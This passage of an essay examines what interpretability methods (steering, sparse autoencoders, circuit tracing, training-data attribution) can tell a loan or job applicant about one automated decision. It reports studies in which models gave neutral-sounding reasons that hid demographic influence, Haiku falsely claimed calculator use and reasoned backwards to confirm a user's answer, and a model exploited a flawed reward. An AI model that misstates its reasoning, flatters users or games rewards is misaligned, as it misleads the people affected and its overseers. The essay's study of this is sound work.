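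Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to explanation. They recommend explanations such as telling a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. They object to rules that treat seeing a system's inner workings as the ideal. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee said that an AI system with a substantial effect on somebody's life should not be deployed unless it could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that such a rule could keep neural networks out of the fields where they might do most good, and where human officials can't meet that standard either.

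This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Felix would have given Ana an equally deep explanation, since he would have given her a sentence about people who move. But the evidence about misstated reasons supports the argument less well than it seems to. If officials often misdescribe why they decided, perhaps somebody should check their decisions more closely, for instance by testing the officials with made-up files. We could treat people and machines alike either by relaxing the standard for machines or by raising the one for people.

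People may also have reasons for not asking to examine Felix's brain that don't apply to a network. Nobody can currently read his neurons well enough to explain the refusal, and if somebody could, Felix would have a strong claim to privacy. The bank may want to protect its trade secrets, but its network has no private thoughts. Applicants may accept an official's explanation only because they can't decently ask for more, even if they would like to know more.

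The rule about stakes can also require stricter treatment of machines than of people. Felix might handle a few hundred applications a year, while a network can handle all of a large bank's applications and repeat a mistake in thousands of them. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also affect everybody in the country, so wide reach isn't unique to machines. That is correct, but because a bank's network reaches more people than Felix, it should normally face a higher standard. They also grant that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

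### Replies to the parity argument

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in a 2022 paper, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply the argument to automated transport, which might be such a case because every car with the same software could make the same mistake. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, "it took the road to be clear" may be true and may be just what a human driver would have said, but the manufacturer still has to find out what went wrong inside the system.

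Zerilli could accept this, since he agrees that engineers need deeper explanations to deal with malfunctions. The harder issue is whether Ana needs one too. One reason to think she does is that the same sentence tells her less about a network than about a person. If Felix says that recent movers are a bad risk, she can be fairly sure he would think again about someone whose house had burned down, because she knows roughly how people think. She can't assume this of a network, which may treat a fire and an eviction for unpaid rent identically. To be as well informed about the network as she is about Felix, she needs to know more about how it handles unusual cases. But the bank could find that out by running the network on such cases, so this argument supports a fuller explanation of the network's behaviour without showing that she needs its weights.

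Peters's objection that people tend to live up to the reasons they give, and networks don't, is also a reply to the parity argument. On this view, Felix's statement to Ana reports what was in his head on Tuesday and can also influence what he does on Wednesday. A perfect record of Tuesday would leave out that influence.

Later research on choice blindness fits this idea well. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people for their views on political issues and secretly reversed some of the answers. The participants corrected only about half of the changes. Their views later moved towards the false answers, and the shift lasted at least a week. It was considerably larger among participants who had been asked to argue for the answers they thought were theirs.

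People can thus come to follow a reason they never had. If Felix really refused Ana because of her surname, but told her and himself that it was because of her move, he may be harder on movers from then on. He would be more predictable, as Peters expects, and the next applicant who had moved would get a more accurate explanation than Ana did. But that applicant might also be refused a loan because of what began as an excuse. When people regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give, their explanations become more reliable, but this is good for applicants only if the reasons are good.

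### What Felix can do next

The record of Felix's brain leaves Ana with the same unanswered questions about default rates and fairness as the network's eleven numbers do. Yet his brain is far more complicated than the network, and few people would doubt that he has beliefs and acts on them. The gap between causes and reasons therefore comes from using a description of a mechanism to settle whether a decision was right. It can't be due to the network's simplicity or to its being a machine, so a machine with a mind as rich as Felix's would leave the same gap.

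The important difference is that Felix can reconsider if Ana tells him, after the refusal, that she moved to be nearer her work. The network has no input for that fact, so running it again would give −2 again. A language model could read a letter from her and might change its recommendation, but somebody at the bank would still have to decide whether such letters should count.

Felix can also apologise. If he finds that he confused Ana's file with someone else's, he can admit his mistake and try to put it right. A computer can print "sorry", but an apology normally comes from someone who accepts responsibility, which here would have to be a person or the bank itself. Zerilli and colleagues think machines shouldn't have to be more transparent than people just because there is no one inside them to blame. They argue that people need the threat of punishment only to keep them from temptations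 that machines don't have. That may be true of the network, but the bank that trained it can be tempted, for instance to save money by never checking refusals.

Finally, Ana can judge Felix's later decisions by the reason he gave her, whether or not it was the true cause of her refusal. If he approves another recent mover the following week, she can ask him what the difference was. If he answered "I was hungry when I saw you," he would be admitting that he owes her a new decision. A bank that commits to standing by the reasons it gives for its network's decisions needs someone with the authority to overrule the score.

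European law already gives some people access to such a person. Where the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because a contract requires it or the customer has agreed to it, the customer can demand that a person intervene, and she can give her point of view and contest the result. How much this helps depends on the reviewer. Chatziathanasiou cautions that judges may trust a program's recommendation too much, and cites research in which warnings did little to prevent this. If Felix became the reviewer for a bank that used Ana's network, he would need to be willing to disagree with the −2 and to know enough about how the score was made to tell when he should.

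## What internal features can tell a person about a decision

With Ana's network, a reviewer like Felix could read eleven numbers to decide when to overrule the score. Researchers could give him less information if the bank used a large language model to read applications and recommend decisions. They can look for a feature that represents a fact about the applicant, such as a recent move or a foreign surname, and then alter that feature to see whether the recommendation changes.

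### Finding a direction and pushing on it

The activation of one layer is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a language model, so we can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in that space. The standard method is to run the model on two groups of inputs that differ in one respect and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Suppose there are $N$ pairs of loan applications, identical except that one has a name typical of group B and the other a name typical of group W. If $h_{i,B}$ and $h_{i,W}$ are the activations for pair $i$ at some layer, the direction is

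$$\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,B}-h_{i,W}\right)$$

Steering means adding a multiple of this direction while the model runs:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\mu$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives a stronger push towards group B, and a negative one pushes towards group W. The only internal layer in Ana's network has two units, so her activation is the point (6, 8) and Ben's is (6, 0). If they were the only pair, the direction from Ben to Ana would be (0, 8). Adding it once to Ben's activation gives him the same activation as Ana, and the network then refuses his loan.

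Editing instead sets the position along the direction to a fixed value:

$$v' = v-\left(\langle v,u\rangle-b\right)u$$

Here $v$ is the original activation, $u$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along that direction, and $b$ is the target value for that measurement. A natural choice for $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which researchers treat as neutral. Two applicants whose activations differed only along this direction would then have the same activation.

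### Sparse autoencoders

To compute a difference of means, researchers must already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for features without being given a list. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the two steps as

$$z=\sigma\left(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

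The list $z$ contains each feature's activity level, and $\hat x$ is the reconstructed activation. The function $\sigma$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that without sparseness the autoencoder could simply copy its input, because the dictionary can have tens of thousands or even millions of entries. A common remedy is to penalise the total activity in $z$ during training, which encourages the autoencoder to learn recurring patterns.

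The features come without names, so researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature most and label it with what those texts have in common. Liu and Deng object that such a label describes only when the feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers can set its entry in $z$ to zero, let the model finish its calculation, and see how the output changes.

### Equal outcomes, different activations

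In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) applied these methods to mortgage decisions. They made up 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, county, loan amount and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name typical of Black applicants and the other a name typical of White applicants. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, had to approve or deny each application. It approved 27.27% of those with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names, a gap that chance could easily produce.

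Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations started near zero, grew through the layers to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, and then dropped to about 8 in the last. In the two layers where Tripathy and Buckmann compared this difference with the activations themselves, it was only about 1% of their size.

They then took 32 applicants with White-associated names whom the model had approved, and steered their activations towards those of the other group. Adding 40 times the average difference in the middle layers (18 to 24 of 48) turned almost every approval into a denial. The same change had little effect in early or late layers. Steering rarely turned a denial into an approval for applicants in either group.

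As a check, they computed differences between names from the same racial group. These reversed far fewer decisions, which suggests that swapping one name for another doesn't fully explain the effect. But these differences were also much shorter, so multiplying them by 40 gave a weaker push, which may account for part of the contrast. Results in two other models were mixed. Qwen2.5-14B also treated the groups equally and had a growing internal difference, but steering it mostly made applicants with Black-associated names lose their approvals. Llama-3.1-8B became incoherent under steering before its decisions reliably changed.

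Sparse autoencoders didn't find the difference. Tripathy and Buckmann ranked the features at four layers by how closely their activity followed the race the name suggested, and the top features had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

### Present, powerful and irrelevant

In 1,478 of the 1,500 pairs, both applicants got the same decision. Researchers could reverse decisions by amplifying the model's representation of race, but at its normal strength the difference between the two names didn't affect the result in those pairs. An applicant who heard that the model contains a representation of race that can reverse its decisions would probably conclude that race had counted against her, which would be wrong for nearly everyone in the experiment.

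One more unit would give Ana's network the same property. Let unit 3 be 0.1 for applicants with a foreign surname and 0 for everyone else, and change the last step to

$$\text{score}=\text{unit 1}-\text{unit 2}-\max(0,\;\text{unit 3}-1)$$

Unit 3 never gets close to 1, so it doesn't change anyone's score. A researcher comparing applicants with foreign and local surnames would still correctly find a difference of 0.1 on unit 3. If she added 40 times that difference to Ben's activation, unit 3 would rise from 0 to 4, his score would fall from 6 to 3, and he would lose his loan. Neither result would give an applicant with a foreign surname reason to think that her surname had lowered her score.

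In the mortgage experiment, a difference of 1% was multiplied by 40, so the addition was about 40% as large as the activation itself, far more than a change of name normally causes. Grindrod notes that steering often has to raise a feature above its usual range before anything noticeable happens. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly argues that a direction which reliably shifts behaviour lets researchers control the model. Further evidence is needed to show that the model's own computation uses that direction for the concept.

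Even when approval rates are equal overall, the name can change individual decisions. In 12 pairs the model approved only the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 10 pairs only the one with the Black-associated name. These cases nearly cancel out in the totals, but each of the 22 refused applicants would have been approved under the other name. The cause could be the particular names rather than race. Either way, an applicant could discover the effect without looking inside the model, by running the same application through it with the other name.

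Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to test the internals of models as well as their outputs. An internal difference that doesn't change the outputs in one audit might matter under other conditions, so regulators have good reason to look for it. But that difference isn't evidence about why the model refused a particular person.

### A preference that appeared with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a language model's bias can depend heavily on the details in its prompt. They asked models to screen résumés and varied the names to suggest the candidate's race and gender. With simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then kept those instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name,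 location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12% appeared, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. With one company's description, the preference persisted after they removed all the phrases about diversity.

Keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasoning. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. The model never mentioned that signal in its reasoning and gave neutral-sounding grounds instead. A rejected candidate who asked this model "why me?" could have received a plausible answer that left out the demographic signal that had changed the decision.

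For four open models, the researchers computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. They then edited the activations to the neutral midpoint at every layer and text position. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every test and usually below 1%. This is better evidence that the models were using these representations than strong steering would have been, because the edit changed the outcomes by removing a difference that was already there.

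The edit also worked when the clue to race wasn't a name. Karvonen and Marks took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse. Editing the race direction greatly reduced that preference, even though the researchers had computed the direction without using any colleges. The colleges may differ in other ways that employers care about, but this result suggests that race accounted for a large part of the preference.

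### Testing one candidate's file

These figures describe groups, so even where the gap was 12%, race or gender may not have changed the result for most candidates. Suppose such a model rejects a White man called Dan, who wants to know whether his race or gender made the difference. An auditor with access to the model could check as follows.

1. Run Dan's file again unchanged, several times if the model's answers vary, to make sure that it really does reject him.
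2. Run it with the race and gender directions set to their neutral values and every word of the file left as it was.
3. Run it with edits of the same size along random directions, in case any disturbance would change the answer.

If only the second step gets him an interview, his race or gender, as the model represented it, probably made the difference. Replacing his name would be simpler and wouldn't require access to the activations. The internal test is more useful when a file contains clues that can't be replaced without changing something else. For example, changing Morehouse to Emory on a graduate's résumé would change the candidate's education as well as his apparent race.

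The test assumes that the edit removes race and gender and changes nothing else. Editing lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also changed the average acceptance rate by up to 1.8% in settings without bias. A few candidates might therefore get a different decision only because the edited model processes résumés slightly differently.

The random edits in the third step wouldn't necessarily reveal this problem. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a direction associated with one kind of mistake in medical questions. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing ten random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points. Liu attributes this to the direction's heavy overlap with those the model needs to answer correctly. If the race direction overlapped in the same way with one for,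 say, the quality of someone's degree, Dan's test could give a misleading result even if none of the random edits changed the decision.

The edit may also miss part of what it is meant to remove. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that a model represents in a way that a single direction doesn't capture. If the model represented race partly in this way, it might still reject Dan because of his race after the edit.

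There is also a problem with the neutral midpoint, which shows up in Ana's network if we edit unit 2.

| Value of unit 2 | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (8 for Ana, 0 for Ben) | −2 | 6 |
| Midpoint (4 for both) | 2 | 2 |
| The other person's value | 6 | −2 |

At the midpoint, the bank treats Ana and Ben equally by refusing them both. An auditor who tested only Ana's file would see a refusal both before and after the edit, and might report that unit 2 made no difference. But Ana would have got the loan with Ben's value. The auditor should therefore also run the file with each group's average value. The midpoint is a sensible setting for a bank that wants equal treatment from now on, but it doesn't correspond to any comparison Ana asked about.

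### Features that predict better than they control

Researchers often detect features with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, but *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that the information may have no effect on what the model does.

In Liu's medical study, for example, Llama-3.1-8B sometimes got a question wrong after long reasoning although it usually got the same question right. A probe could distinguish these mistakes from the model's other mistakes 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind, which is a modest but reliable signal. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering with directions of this kind on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved the answers. Liu also cites a study of clinical triage by Basu and colleagues, in which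 a model's activations separated hazardous cases from others almost perfectly, but four methods of intervening failed to turn this into better decisions. If that model sent a patient home, the danger to him would have been readable in its activations, but that wouldn't have helped him.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, help to explain such failures. For a small push along a direction, they show that the effect on how likely a model is to express a concept is approximately a product:

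$$\text{effect}\approx\text{capacity}\times\text{responsiveness}\times\text{alignment}$$

Capacity is how strongly the rest of the model reacts to a push in that direction. Responsiveness depends on whether the model already gives words for the concept a probability that is neither close to zero nor close to one. Alignment is how much the push favours those words over others. In tests with 50 concepts and four models, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was poor, a push towards a concept could suppress it.

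All three depend on the text the model is reading, so a direction that works on average might do nothing on Dan's résumé or have the opposite effect. Shafran and Geva found a partial remedy. They restricted probes to directions that affect the rest of the model, which improved typical steering results by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection by only about 3%. But their measure concerns the words a model is about to produce, and a hiring decision may depend on a longer chain of steps.

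Conversely, an auditor who can't read something from a model's activations hasn't shown that it has no influence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that steering one Llama model to name countries' capitals produced the right answer 88% of the time. The logit lens, a common way of reading a model's likely answer from its activations, had the right answer among its top ten only 5.6% of the time.

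Even when a model has the right information and could use it, something else in the file may outweigh it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) asked models how to behave in various countries and sometimes added a false claim about local custom. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly when told only the country, it was right 25.5% of the time once the false claim was added. Blocking the claim inside the model raised this to 88.9%, so the model had still had the right information when it answered wrongly.

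Ana might face something similar if she sent the bank a letter saying she had moved closer to work. Researchers might find a clear trace of the letter in the model's activations. That would show that the model had processed the letter, but to learn whether it had affected the recommendation, the bank would have to run her application again without the letter.

### Doubtful labels

Suppose the bank told her that its model has a feature for foreign surnames and that this feature was inactive when the model processed her file. She would need to know how reliably the feature responds to foreign surnames. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activate a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded to those too. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that appeared easy to interpret, 82 responded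 to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Human judges found most of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from those that activated it. Features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average, so finer labels may lead to more misses.

The choice of autoencoder can also matter. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which are among the simplest features. Deleting such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce the word. But when they compared families of autoencoders on the same model, features for the same words were necessary in some families and nearly redundant in another. Cho and colleagues think more complex features are probably at least as unstable, but they haven't shown this.

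The bank could therefore also influence its own explanation by trying several autoencoders and reporting the one in which the surname feature does nothing. A regulator could prevent that by specifying the method in advance or requiring the result to hold across several. Liu and Deng's test also helps, because an auditor can switch off a feature on Ana's own file, however it is labelled. If the recommendation stays the same, that feature wasn't necessary for it, although other features may have carried the same information.

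### What Ana could learn

Suppose the bank's larger model passes all these tests. Researchers find a feature for recent moves and show that it was active on Ana's file and that she would have been approved if it had taken the same value as on Ben's. She would then have a good answer to "why me rather than Ben?"

Internal features could be most useful to an applicant if the model groups people in ways the application form doesn't mention. In Zednik's example, a fraud victim is classed as foolhardy. If researchers found a feature that responds to both reckless gamblers and fraud victims, and the victim's score rose when they neutralised it, the victim would know what to object to.

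A feature is less helpful to someone who wants to know what to change, because an applicant can't edit activations. Ana would need to know how many years at her address would lower the feature enough to change the decision, and the bank could find that out by varying the answers on her form. To explain how the facts on her form led to the feature and then to the refusal, researchers would have to trace a circuit.

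The feature also would not show that people who move default more often, or that a higher default rate would justify refusing them. A label can make this easy to miss. If researchers called the same feature "unreliable borrower", Ana might think the bank had discovered that about her, when somebody had only chosen the name after reading the texts that activated the feature.

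## What a traced circuit can tell a person about a decision

A traced circuit is a mechanistic explanation of a single output. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that neural networks suit this kind of explanation, which he describes with a phrase from the philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, "explaining why by explaining how". On this view, Ana understands why the model refused her once she knows which of its parts acted on which others to produce the refusal. Rabiza adds that practical considerations and people's interests determine how detailed the description should be, so he isn't proposing to give her the model's weights.

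### Tracing one answer

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published a detailed method for tracing circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

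1. **Replace.** The researchers train a second network to imitate the calculations in the model's layers, using features that people can read more easily. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what a layer will compute instead of reconstructing an activation. Haiku's replacement had 30 million features. It doesn't imitate attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, so the researchers copy the attention pattern from the original run. Wherever the imitation is inaccurate, they add an "error node" to make up the difference.
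2. **Draw the graph.** Each active feature becomes a point, and an arrow shows how strongly one feature pushed another up or down on this particular text.
3. **Prune.** They remove the points and arrows that had little influence on the answer. This usually leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand and label the groups. In the example, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin".
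4. **Intervene.** The graph describes the imitation, so they test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", it answered "Sacramento".

The strength of an arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\rightarrow t}=a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is the weight between them. Ana's network needs no replacement, so we can draw its graph directly. Her missed payment sends 1 × 10 = 10 to unit 2 and her year at the address sends 1 × (−2) = −2, which makes 8. Unit 2 then sends −8 to the score and unit 1 sends 6.

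The biggest arrow doesn't always come from the factor that made the difference. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to score highly on a flawed scoring system, which gave extra credit for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". General features about recipes contributed most to this answer, and features for the scoring system's flaws contributed only weakly. But when the researchers suppressed those weak features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

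### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. A pruned graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows. A trained researcher usually needs an hour or two to see the overall picture, and longer to check it.

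The figure of a quarter may not hold for loan applications. The method might do worse on them, since longer texts produce larger graphs. Its treatment of attention could also be a problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. If a bank asked its model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph of the answer might show little more than that the model had picked the letter next to "refuse".

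By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, which matters for "why me rather than Ben?" Ben's five years at his address cancel his missed payment, so his unit 2 is at zero. A graph of his approval would show only his income, although the bank would have refused him if he had moved as recently as Ana. Ameisen and colleagues avoided a similar problem by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and examining every feature that was active for either. An engineer could do the same with Ana and Ben.

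### A calculation that started from the answer

The clearest case of a circuit contradicting a stated rationale comes from three maths problems that Lindsey and colleagues gave to Haiku. One required finding the square root of 0.64 as an intermediate step. Haiku wrote 0.8, and the graph showed that it had reached this answer by taking the square root of 64.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't work out directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

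In the last problem, the user said that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4. This reads like an independent calculation that happens to confirm the user's answer. According to the graph, the model had worked backwards. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for "4 ÷ 5 = 0.8", and those produced the 0.8. (The true cosine, in radians, is about 0.76, so the invented figure doesn't even look suspicious.)

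The researchers tested this by suppressing each group of features in the path. Suppressing the features for "4 ÷ 5 = 0.8" made an answer starting with 8 less likely, and suppressing those for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the model away from 0.8. They then changed the user's suggestion. In the cosine problem, Haiku's working consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku kept finding the right root and the right answer, despite some second-guessing.

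Something similar could happen at a bank. Suppose a branch manager adds a note to Ana's file saying "I'd turn this one down", and the model refuses her and writes that her missed payment and recent move make her a bad risk. A circuit might show that the note caused the refusal and that the model then picked facts to fit it. Ana would learn that the model hadn't refused her for the reasons in her letter.

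The bank could also discover the note's influence by deleting the note and running the file again, just as changing the user's suggestion exposed the problem with the cosine calculation. The graph also showed exactly where the suggestion entered the calculation. It didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method takes attention as given. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find. They warn that a safety audit using their present method could easily miss the computation that matters. So if engineers found no path from the manager's note to the refusal, that alone wouldn't show that the note was harmless.

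### Words the model doesn't write

A more recent method identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They average this effect over a thousand texts. The words with the strongest directions at any moment form a readable list. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept in 54% of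 trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Like a feature, a word on the list can be present without affecting the result. If "fraud" appeared there while a bank's model was reading Ana's form, she would want to know, but its presence alone wouldn't show that it affected the decision. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and two tasks. "Spanish" was on the list during both, and they replaced it with "French". Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

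Information can also affect the result without appearing on the list. When the model continued a text, it broke the lines at the right width, but no character counts appeared on the list. The listed words never captured more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Ana's surname may therefore have counted against her even if "foreign" is not on the list. It is an open question whether a loan decision would depend on the part of the activations that researchers can read in this way.

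### More than one circuit

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass too. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network that had learned XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

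We can infer little from these counts about how many circuits would fit a language model's decision, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one whose steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Some of the 85 circuits might fail this stricter test, but two different labels for the same activations could both pass it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, observe that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

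Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough. For an applicant, the answer depends on what the rival circuits disagree about. Suppose Grace applies to Ana's bank with an income of 32 and otherwise the same answers as Ana. Her unit 1 is 2 and her unit 2 is 8, so she scores −6. Without unit 1 she would score −8, and without unit 2 she would score 2, so the bank would refuse her either way. Each unit on its own is a circuit that reproduces her refusal. If the bank mentions only the circuit for missed payments, Grace may wait two years until her missed payments no longer count, and then be refused again because of her income.

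Engineers may find two circuits that both fit the bank's decision to refuse Grace a loan. The bank should tell her which changes would have got her the loan, since these are the same whichever circuit the engineers prefer. If the circuits agree on which facts mattered and differ only in their internal steps, Grace loses nothing when the bank picks the simpler one. But one circuit might run through a feature for people who have recently moved house, and the other through a feature for people who have recently arrived in the country. The bank should then run more tests and, if they don't settle the matter, tell her that both circuits fit. Mentioning only the first would hide possible grounds for a discrimination complaint.

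A circuit can also be accurate for applicants in general and wrong for one of them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers mix examples of two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms, existing methods can merge the mechanisms into one circuit. It proposes sorting the examples by the connections the model uses for them before searching for circuits. In Ana's network, a circuit for refusals in general would include both units, though unit 2 played no part in refusing Carl, who had a low income and no missed payments. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field's methods, notes that the circuit researchers find is sensitive to the contrasting inputs they choose. That choice also affects which question the circuit answers.

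### A report for Ana

A limited search of research papers from 2025 onwards found none that traced the circuit behind a credit decision. The search didn't cover hiring or benefits decisions, so examples may exist there. The mortgage and hiring studies of internal features altered directions in the activations but did not trace the path to a decision.

We therefore have to imagine an ideal report. Suppose the bank's larger model scores applicants exactly as the small network does, the manager's note is in Ana's file, and engineers have traced everything correctly.

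| What the engineers could tell Ana | What it answers | What she could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model read an income of 36, one missed payment and one year at her address. | Cause | Did I really miss that payment? |
| The missed payment activated a feature for "missed payments not offset by a settled address", and her year there weakened it slightly. | Cause | Why should an address offset a missed payment? |
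| That feature took 8 points off the 6 she had for her income, and she needed 5. | Cause | Who chose 5, and why? |
| The manager's note had no influence on the score. | Cause, by ruling one out | Would anybody have read a note from me? |
| With the feature at Ben's value, the model approves her. Ben's was zero because he has spent five years at his address. | Contrast with Ben | Do people who stay put repay more often? |
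| A year ago the feature was inactive, because she had missed no payments. | Contrast with last year | Should one missed payment count for so much? |
| An income of 43, four and a half years at her address, or no missed payments would have got her the loan. | Contrast with an approval today | Why is there no exception for people who move for work? |

This is far more than applicants get now, and the first four rows would let her check whether the bank's letter gave the true reason. The bank could have obtained most of the last three rows without tracing, by changing her form and rerunning the model. Tracing also reveals the feature that connects her address with her missed payment, which she might never have guessed from the form. It makes the statement about the note more reliable too, because the engineers can follow every path from the note as well as delete it.

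The engineers still couldn't use the graph to explain to her why each year at an address is worth 2 points. The graph includes that number, but it traces the decision only from her form onward, and training had set the number before she applied.

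## Training history and training data as explanations of one decision

To find out why a year at an address is worth 2 points, Ana has to ask how the bank trained its network. The eleven numbers explain why the network gave her form a score of −2, but not why it came to score forms like hers that way. That depends on the past borrowers in the training data and on how the training went.

A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray that looks like a tumour, or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Søgaard uses this comparison and also shows that one kind of explanation can hold without the other. Training starts from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that a network will start with exactly the weights another network reached by training. The two networks would give every applicant the same score by the same steps, though only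 one had been trained. If Ana's bank had got its eleven numbers by chance in this way, they would still explain her −2, but past borrowers would have played no part in it.

### Ten past borrowers

Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output. The simplest method, leave-one-out, is to retrain the model without one example and see how the output changes.

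Suppose another bank uses a much simpler model. The model finds the past borrowers who gave the same answers as the applicant, and it refuses her if their default rate is above a limit. Ten past borrowers gave the same answers as Ana, and four of them defaulted. Training this model only requires counting, so we can retrain it by hand.

| Change to the ten records | Default rate | Limit of 35% | Limit of 30% |
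|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 = 40% | refused | refused |
| Remove one defaulter | 3 of 9 = 33% | approved | refused |
| Remove two defaulters | 2 of 8 = 25% | approved | approved |
| One defaulter repays instead | 3 of 10 = 30% | approved | approved |

With a limit of 35%, removing any one of the four defaulters gets Ana the loan, so the decision depended on each of these strangers. With a limit of 30%, removing one changes nothing but removing two gets her the loan, so the decision depended on the records together and not on any single one. A leave-one-out test would then wrongly indicate that none of the four mattered.

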